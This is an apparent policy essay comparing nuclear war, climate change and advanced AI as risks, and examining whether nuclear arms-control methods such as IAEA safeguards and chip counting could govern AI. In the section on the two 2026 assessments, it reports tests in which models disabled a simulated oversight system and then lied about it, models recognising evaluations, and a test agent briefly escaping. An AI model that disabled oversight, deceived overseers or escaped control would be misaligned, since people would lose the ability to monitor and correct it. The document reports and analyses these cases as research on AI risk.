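The best-known famine estimates come from a team led from Rutgers University, which in 2022 ran climate, crop and fishery models for nuclear wars of six sizes. In these models, bombs start city fires large enough to lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and reduces sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

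In the smallest of these wars, India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. The blasts kill 27 million people, and by the end of the second year 255 million have no food. In the largest, 4,400 weapons with higher yields hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe. The attacks kill 360 million people, and famine threatens more than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries the team modelled. Calories from the world's main crops fall by about 7 per cent after the smallest war and about 90 per cent after the largest. PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* describes later modelling of corn alone, which gives similar drops of 7 and 80 per cent.

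The famine figures depend heavily on what the survivors do. The Rutgers team assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock. On those assumptions, a war with 500 weapons leaves 2.5 billion people without food. If people instead ate all the livestock grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world, the same war would leave enough food for everyone.

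Governments are unlikely to share food perfectly after a nuclear war, but they could do much better than the worst case. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, reviews research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. For example, farmers could move crops to warmer regions, and coastal countries could grow seaweed. Other studies in the review find that even a small nuclear exchange would severely disrupt trade. Jehn concludes that cooperation is the limiting factor, since it would be physically possible to produce enough food with existing technology.

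The amount of soot a nuclear war would produce is also uncertain. According to Jehn, estimates of how well modern cities burn vary so widely that nuclear winter is impossible under some and certain under others. Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal influences their work.

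That may be so, but we can't tell from a motive whose soot estimate is right. Jehn gives better reasons to be cautious about both camps. Outsiders can't easily get the data and code behind the sceptical work from Los Alamos, so they can't reproduce it. The studies that predict severe cooling come from a small group of researchers, and many of the studies rely on the same simulations.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) largely avoids taking sides. It finds that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the detonation to the effects on society, and it includes no modelling of its own. It proposes more realistic scenarios for others to model, the largest with 2,000 warheads, and says a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The scenario behind the figure of 5 billion uses more than twice as many weapons as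 the largest of these, so that figure belongs at the top of the range.

Most other long-term effects are small compared with famine. Nuclear explosions and smoke would damage the ozone layer, and the extra ultraviolet light could cause more than 75,000 deaths in some cases, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026). That is more than half of Hiroshima's death toll, but it would hardly change the total for any of the wars above.

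### How likely is a nuclear war?

Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. The 81 years since Nagasaki rule out only very high rates. If the chance of a nuclear attack were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be about 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 92 per cent. The historical record is therefore consistent with two rates that differ by a factor of ten.

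Analysts estimate the likelihood of nuclear war by breaking the path to war into steps or by asking people to judge how likely it is. Martin Hellman, an American engineer and cryptographer, used the first method in 2008. He multiplied the historical rate of dangerous incidents by his estimates of the chance that an incident becomes a crisis and that a crisis becomes a war. He estimated a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent chance per year of a war that begins with a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Most of that range comes from the escalation steps, for which there is almost no historical data.

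Williams and colleagues asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045. The median specialist said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster said 1 per cent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year if spread evenly over the period. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) also compared specialists with skilled forecasters, in a pilot study, partly because the amount of disagreement gives some idea of how uncertain the forecasts are. By that measure, the fivefold gap between the two well-informed groups in the Williams survey indicates a lot of uncertainty.

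### Deaths from climate change

Climate change is already happening, so the uncertainty is in how much harm it will do each year. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the 1850 to 1900 average and 2025 about 1.44°C warmer. 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries keep all their pledges.

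The WHO expects climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. That is nearly twice the Hiroshima death toll every year, and about 5 million deaths over the two decades. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a similar figure for 2050 and expected more than half of the deaths to be in Africa.

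The IPCC also reported a projection of more than 9 million deaths a year by the end of the century, 36 times the WHO's figure. This projection assumes very high emissions, with more warming than is expected under current policies. It also extends half a century further than the WHO's and uses a different method. Researchers estimate from past records how death rates change with temperature, then apply the result to a hotter world.

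The WHO's number is probably too low even for its own period. It dates from 2014 and leaves out deaths from river floods, war and economic damage. It also projected only about 38,000 deaths from heat in 2030. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, has since estimated that heat killed about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Many of them would have died without climate change, but a 2021 study of 43 countries attributed 37 per cent of heat deaths to human-caused warming. Applying that share to the Lancet Countdown's estimate gives about 200,000 deaths a year from heat alone. This figure is rough because the studies cover different places and years, and it doesn't subtract the deaths from cold that warmer winters prevent.

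### What two scientific assessments found about AI

Two large international assessments of AI appeared in 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the panel that produced the other, so they are less independent of each other than they look.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and its chapter on the subject gives no probability. Some of the experts it cites think AI could cause human extinction, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring them will notice the danger in time. According to the report, loss of control would require systems that are able to escape human control, tend to use that ability, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

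There is limited evidence for the first two. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability might not appear until after release. But the models failed on long tasks and could not reliably complete steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control.

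That judgement is based on evidence published before December 2025, when the length of tasks that AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. OpenAI's test agent escaped after that evidence was published. The escape was only temporary, but it happened outside a simulation.

Several AI companies reportedly added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests don't show how large that risk is, and experts still don't know how far the difficulty of getting materials would hold back an amateur who has good instructions.

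The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, released on 1 July 2026, warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel's 40 members include fraud, disinformation and financial manipulation alongside biotechnology in their examples of misuse, so "catastrophic" here doesn't always mean mass death. They give no probability in their summary, and they say they can't yet draw confident conclusions about the danger of AI-assisted pandemics.

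Their strongest evidence concerns cyberattacks. On a test that asks AI agents to reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. One model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But defenders can use the same ability to repair software, and we can't infer from a test score how many people would die if attackers exploited flaws before defenders fixed them.

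The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so its members could not assess whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, which is one of the most direct ways AI could kill millions of people.

Johnson says the panel warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", whether it acts alone or people misuse it, which is stronger than the panel's own words. The wording matches a remark by Bengio in an interview that appears in Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause such harm as it improves. It is much easier to show that safety can't be guaranteed than to show that a danger exists, since scientists cannot guarantee the safety of most powerful technologies.

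### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It asked 169 people, both specialists and superforecasters, to predict disasters and paid them for accuracy and for persuading others. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. The participants argued for months and hardly changed each other's minds. Their median answers for the period up to 2100 were:

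| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists in that subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction through AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The specialists' estimates make AI more likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was the more likely cause. Both groups put AI well ahead as a cause of extinction. Reasonable choices about whom to ask and how many deaths to set as the threshold can therefore reverse the order of the risks.

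The specialists may give higher numbers because they know more. They may also have chosen their field because they were already worried about the risk, which would make them an unrepresentative group. Superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record on forecasting human extinction.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI specialists had put it at 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the resolved questions. Both should probably revise their 2022 views of AI, but how much the danger has grown can't be inferred from faster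 progress alone, because defences may improve too.

In another 2025 study by the institute, specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. That threshold is close to Hiroshima's toll, which makes this the AI forecast nearest to a literal "AI Hiroshima". The median specialist put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model available in 2025 already appeared to have done so. They also thought that safeguards on models and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA could reverse most of that increase. Governments could require both through fairly ordinary rules.

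Surveys of AI researchers give higher probabilities for much worse outcomes. In late 2023 a survey of 2,778 researchers found a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents, asked only about cases in which people fail to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. Those cases are a subset of the first outcome and can't be more likely than it, so the wording of the question affected the answers at least as much as the difference in content did. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI, but he didn't define the phrase, so his estimate isn't comparable with the others.

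Different expectations about the pace of AI progress may also explain only part of the disagreement among experts. The UN panel describes a recent exercise in which economists, AI researchers and superforecasters predicted economic growth under several scenarios of AI progress. Most of the disagreement remained even when everyone assumed the same scenario. Something similar could be true of predictions about catastrophe. Two people could agree on what AI will be able to do by 2030 and still disagree about whether anyone will lose control of it.

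### Observed, measured and inferred

Estimates of deaths from a nuclear war start from observation. Doctors and engineers studied what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments later ran more than 2,000 test explosions. The only step not tested directly is whether smoke from burning cities would darken the sky. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, as the models predict. But those fires lifted at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, while even the smallest war the Rutgers team modelled would produce 5 million tonnes.

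Scientists measure global warming directly and can compare old projections with what happened. They use models to estimate how many deaths the warming causes. These models can be badly wrong about a particular country or disease, but researchers can correct them as new data arrive each year.

There is no past AI catastrophe to study and no instrument that measures the risk, so people infer it from what models do in tests, how quickly they are improving, how a capable system might behave, and how companies and governments might respond. Several of those steps are arguments, and a reader who rejects one can reasonably put the total near zero. An estimate of 5 per cent for AI therefore mainly reflects how convincing someone finds an argument, whereas an estimate of 250,000 climate deaths comes from data and a model that others can check. This difference doesn't make the AI risk small. In 1940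 a physicist could have correctly inferred the danger of an atomic bomb, but only from theory and laboratory results.

### A hypothetical calculation

Analysts often compare dangers by expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. Suppose one danger has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 140,000 people, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 5 billion. The first has 1,400 expected deaths a year and the second has 500,000, about 357 times as many, although the first is a hundred times more likely to happen.

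The ranking depends on the least certain number, the chance of the larger disaster. If that chance were 1 in 3.6 million, the two dangers would rank equally, and if it were any lower, the Hiroshima-sized one would rank higher. No historical record could settle which ranking is right, because an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would probably not occur in 5,000 years, roughly the whole of recorded history.

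The death toll matters just as much. If countries kept trading food and prevented the famine, a war might kill 360 million people instead of 5 billion, and the expected deaths would fall from 500,000 to 36,000 a year. The WHO's figure for climate change, 250,000 deaths a year, lies between those two results, so in this example the ranking of nuclear war and climate change depends on the assumption about food trade after a war.

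How large a risk sounds also depends on the period it covers. If an event has a yearly probability *p*, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent compounds to about 7 per cent, or 1 in 14, over a long lifetime of 75 years. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year. That is doubtful for nuclear war, which becomes more likely in a crisis, and even more doubtful for AI, because the systems change so quickly.

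Expected deaths also leave out the generations that would never be born after an extinction, which many people who worry about AI care about most. By this measure, extinction means about 8 billion deaths, only somewhat worse than a war that kills 5 billion. Anyone who also counts future generations will put far more weight on extinction, even at a tiny probability. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this view in *The Precipice* (2020), one of the few works to estimate all three risks on a single scale. His estimates, which he presents as rough personal judgements, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human aims.

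### Speed, recovery and overlap

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. The cooling after a nuclear war would begin within weeks, reach its worst after two or three years and last about a decade. Climate change builds up over decades, which gives governments time to act but also makes it easy to delay. Warming should roughly stop once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, but temperatures would then stay high for centuries. An AI-assisted cyberattack could take hours, and an epidemic could take months. Loss of control could take any amount of time. Bengio and colleagues use the term only where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, so it is by definition irreversible or nearly so.

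The risks also overlap, so simply adding them up could count the same deaths twice. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, cite research suggesting that AI may eventually help a country overcome the technical obstacles to building a nuclear bomb, and may expose nuclear sites to combined cyber, physical and information attacks. Jehn cites researchers who expect climate change to raise the risk of nuclear war. If AI advice during a crisis led to a nuclear exchange, a forecaster could count the deaths under AI or under nuclear weapons.

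The table gives yearly probabilities for nuclear war and AI, calculated by spreading each forecast evenly over its period. The lower figure in each range comes from superforecasters and the higher one from specialists.

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 27 million in the attacks of a regional war; over 5 billion in the worst famine case | About 250,000 a year from 2030 to 2050; over 9 million a year by 2100 with very high emissions | No modelled toll; scenarios run from dozens of deaths to extinction |
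| Yearly probability | 0.05–0.25% for 10 million or more deaths | Already under way | 0.03–0.16% for the death of a tenth of humanity |
| Cumulative probability | 1–5% by 2045 for 10 million or more deaths; 4–8% by 2100 for a tenth of humanity | Further warming nearly certain; its extent depends on emissions | 2–12% by 2100 for a tenth of humanity |
| Speed of onset | Minutes to hours; famine within two years | Decades, with sudden heatwaves and floods | Hours for a cyberattack, months for an epidemic, unknown for loss of control |
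| Reversibility | Climate mostly recovers in 10 to 15 years; society may not | Warming can stop, but lasts for centuries | Varies; loss of control is permanent or nearly so by definition |
| Quality of evidence | Blast effects observed; soot and famine modelled; probability judged | Warming measured; deaths modelled | Some abilities tested; catastrophe inferred |

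## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

A danger as large as nuclear war would not necessarily call for the same rules. A treaty works only if inspectors have something to count, governments can control whoever owns the technology, and few actors could break the limits unnoticed. On these points AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways and differs from them in others:

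| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | What follows for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Two bombs destroyed two cities; a war could kill billions | Possibly as large, but inferred | States will tolerate less intrusion until they believe in the danger |
| Civilian and military uses | Reactors and bombs share materials, but a bomb has no civilian use | One model can serve a hospital, a bank and an army | Limits must be narrow, because a broad ban would cost too much |
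| Great-power rivalry | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China | Two governments have to agree first |
| Physical input | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Inspectors can count chips, though a count tells them less |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it | Controls must work before a model leaves its developer |
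| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies | Each party needs laws that bind its own companies |
| Number of actors | Nine armed states | A handful of leading developers, with others close behind | A deal among the leaders is feasible but may not stay sufficient |
| Visibility of a test | Sensors detect explosions across the world | No outward sign | Parties depend on developers' reports |
| Agreement about the danger | Wide since 1945 | Experts and governments disagree | Talks should start with harms that most governments accept |
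| Speed of change | The material a bomb needs has changed little in decades | Costs and abilities change within months | Someone must have the power to revise the limits quickly |

### Forty-three studies of the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language papers and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without studying any nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing weapons law to AI.

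The works cover four problem areas. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, especially from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew what might be coming and argued over whether to keep it secret. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime security would not keep key AI ideas from rivals for long. Others study security and strategy. In one model of a technology race, spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Work on international institutions often discusses the IAEA, and much of it argues against copying the agency directly. Newer, more optimistic work draws lessons from nuclear power for domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to show that a risk is below a set threshold.

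Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful without supplying a template. People can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to describe a contest between AI powers. Nuclear history also provides warnings. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, suggests that rivals reject rules that lock in one country's lead. Governments also once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, which makes similarly radical plans for AI easier to imagine.

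This is a good answer to critics who think a list of differences is enough to dismiss the comparison, since it's useful to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI. It is a weaker defence of politicians, because an official who proposes an agency on the IAEA model does want a template, so the differences matter. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy, because someone who thought it worthless would be unlikely to study a nuclear case and base recommendations on it.

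### Rivals, owners and users

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear precedent on the grounds that advances in military AI pose comparable, existential-level risks. It adds a practical reason, that people who work on AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The paper grants that no analogy is perfect, and leaves aside chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards to keep the argument simple. Governments would have to believe the first claim, about the scale of harm, but the evidence for it is still indirect. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects states to accept only less burdensome inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as AI security is a low priority for them.

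Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in the nuclear case. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons keep the right to nuclear power and accept inspections of their material. The inspectors' task is easier because most power reactors run on uranium with a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while the IAEA classes uranium as directly usable in a bomb only at 20 per cent or more. AI has no such dividing line, since the same model can find software flaws for defenders and attackers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which want to end a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. An AI treaty would therefore have to cover something much narrower than AI, such as the largest training runs.

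The nuclear comparison holds best for rivalry, since two powers lead and each fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Hostility can still end inspections that both sides had accepted. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The economic stakes are different. Washington and Moscow could agree to build fewer missiles without making anyone poorer, whereas restraint on AI might slow growth. Partly for that reason, most researchers in Hatz's review avoid calling competition over AI as a whole an "arms race".

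Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have owned them ever since, but private companies build most frontier AI. Nuclear power is a better precedent for inspecting private companies, because the IAEA inspects commercial plants too. When states negotiated those inspections, many worried about industrial espionage, and those without nuclear weapons feared a commercial disadvantage. Baker reports that the nuclear-weapon states helped greatly by volunteering to accept inspections at their own commercial plants. In 1998 the IAEA said it had had no substantiated leaks of inspection data since 1970. AI companies would have more to lose from a leak, but governments have persuaded industries to admit inspectors before.

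Ten states have built nuclear weapons in eight decades, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. The number of companies at the frontier of AI is similarly small, which should make a first agreement manageable. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), named after the kind of chip that does most AI work, points out that the number of possible violators grows as dangerous abilities take less computing power to produce. No comparable trend has put nuclear weapons within reach of small companies.

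Nuclear tests are very hard to hide. An international network of about 300 stations monitors sound waves and particles in the air, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. States also have a reason to reveal a bomb, since a secret one deters nobody. Training an AI model is harder to detect because it uses electricity and produces heat like other work in a data centre, and the developers may not learn what the model can do until they test it. Outsiders therefore could not enforce a "test ban" on AI from their own territory, although they can do so for nuclear explosions.

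Rules for AI would also need revising far more often than nuclear rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly reset the limit on training, using tests of what models can do. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without full approval from the European Parliament. Nuclear history supports this approach, since Baker found that the IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, while those that each state had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere.

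### How the IAEA counts plutonium

IAEA inspections, or safeguards, are meant to catch a state that diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons, and to deter others from trying. States without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors' basic unit is the "significant quantity", which the agency's glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (IAEA, 2022). That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

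Much of the work resembles bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 511 kg, the 9 kg gap is more than a significant quantity and the operator must explain it. The cause may be measurement error, which is a serious problem at big plants. An operator who handles 2,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 20 kg without anyone knowing for certain that it was missing. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras, test samples for traces of undeclared work and check that the building matches its plans.

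How often inspectors return depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into bomb parts. The IAEA assumes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20 per cent.

Critics think 8 kg of plutonium is too high a figure for a significant quantity. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advanced weapons programme can make a bomb with as little as 3.5 kg. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. The world's 540 tons of separated plutonium would amount to about 67,500 significant quantities at 8 kg each, and about eight times as many under that proposal. Both sides agree that a nuclear bomb requires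 some minimum amount of material, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for dangerous AI.

The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, which include the United States and China, are a large exception to this. They give the IAEA a list of facilities, and it chooses some to inspect. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reported that the agency could vouch only for material in "selected facilities" in those states. An AI agency working on the same terms would have the least access in the two countries that lead in AI. A better precedent for those two is the treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile bases.

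Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under safeguards. Iraq's programme used buildings next to declared ones, and the IAEA learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that sign it. Iran is the only known state that appears to have pursued a weapon under such a protocol, and inspectors detected undeclared activity there, though not its details. The protocol's record is good, but very few states have tested it.

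### How inspectors could count chips

Several proposals for an AI treaty treat chips as the counterpart of plutonium. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' job into three tasks: checking that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, following each new chip from the factory to an approved site, and finding any hidden chips.

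Many proposals set the limit in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. California's law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ a second at most. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The number of chips needed for a run of 100 days is then:

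- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip, or nearly 8,000 years;
- 100 days = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds;
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At about 1 kilowatt per chip, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, these chips would draw 29 megawatts, enough for more than 20,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide. However, newer chips would reduce the number needed, and so would a longer run, since 10,000 H100s could do the same work in 289 days.

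Detection also starts to fail at around 10,000 chips. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They don't entirely rule out a hidden site with even 100,000 chips if a state actively conceals them.

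The time a hidden site would need to break the rules depends on where the limit lies:

| H100s at the site | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵. Small hidden sites hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁶ because they would need years to exceed it, but someone could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ from a shipping container in under ten months. A lower limit covers more of the models that might be dangerous but is much harder for inspectors to enforce.

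Investigators would also have a great many chips to find. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced, enough for about 35 clusters of 29,000 chips each.

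*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 possible mechanisms by how ready they are. Governments can already inspect data centres, monitor their electricity use and control chip exports. A chip could soon prove its rough location by answering coded messages from a few dozen servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. But the mechanisms a treaty most needs are those that would prove what chips have been doing, and these are still at the research stage. In one design, each chip regularly records a fingerprint of the model during training, and inspectors later rerun parts of the training to check that the fingerprints match.

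Chip-based checks also require trust in whoever made the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a later paper by Baker and several colleagues, warns of untrusted suppliers and says states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspectors, cameras and staff interviews at chip factories. A government with a good laboratory could still tamper with individual chips, so a realistic aim is to make sure that tampering leaves traces, as it does with an IAEA seal.

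### What a count of chips misses

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who steals the file, or downloads it after the developer publishes it, can run the model with a small fraction of the 29,000 chips used to train it. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem because plutonium can't be copied. Developers can't recall a published model, and inspectors who only count chips would miss the copies.

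Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes several ways around a limit. A developer can improve an existing model with further training that stays below the limit when counted separately. If the rules apply only to released models, a developer can train a large "teacher" model, keep it private and use it to train a smaller one for sale.

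Developers could also split up a model's training. In theory, the makers of BLOOM, a published language model, could have disguised its training as 58 separate runs. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights at sites on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can scale to the most advanced models. If it can, inspectors will no longer be able to rely on finding a single enormous data center.

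Al Ramiah and colleagues propose to keep lowering the limit as training gets cheaper, but each reduction means inspectors must look for smaller sites, eventually ones that could pass for a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible.

Most harm would come from running a model, which takes far fewer chips than training it. Giving a model more computing time for each answer can also improve its abilities after the inspection is over. Some dangerous tools may fall well below the limit, because specialised biology models are often small. Only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, according to a summary of the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues.

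According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), the problem arose when people went from correctly observing that computing power is a bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a measure of how easily someone could turn a model into a weapon. The criticism is fair for published models and small tools. It is weaker against using chip limits to prevent a loss of control, because that danger mainly concerns systems more capable than existing ones, and the first of those will probably need very large clusters.

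### What inspectors may see

Inspections can also fail because they reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. They use this to explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons even when both sides would save money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but that doesn't explain why a state so often refuses inspections that could remove its rival's fear.

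In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. The deal survives only if the first state expects to do at least as well by honouring it as by cheating. If we ignore the discount that states apply to future gains, the condition is:

[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *R* is the reward that the cheat would forfeit, *G* is the gain from having the weapon and *c* is the cost of the effort. Suppose *s* is 0.1, *R* is 10, *G* is 50 and *c* is 1. The right side comes to 4 and the left side to 1 + 9*d*, so the chance of detection must be at least one in three. If spies and satellites have only a one in five chance of detecting the effort, the deal needs inspectors. But their reports might give the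 watching state such a military advantage that it would do better to break the deal itself. In that case, no level of inspection would give both states enough reason to keep the deal.

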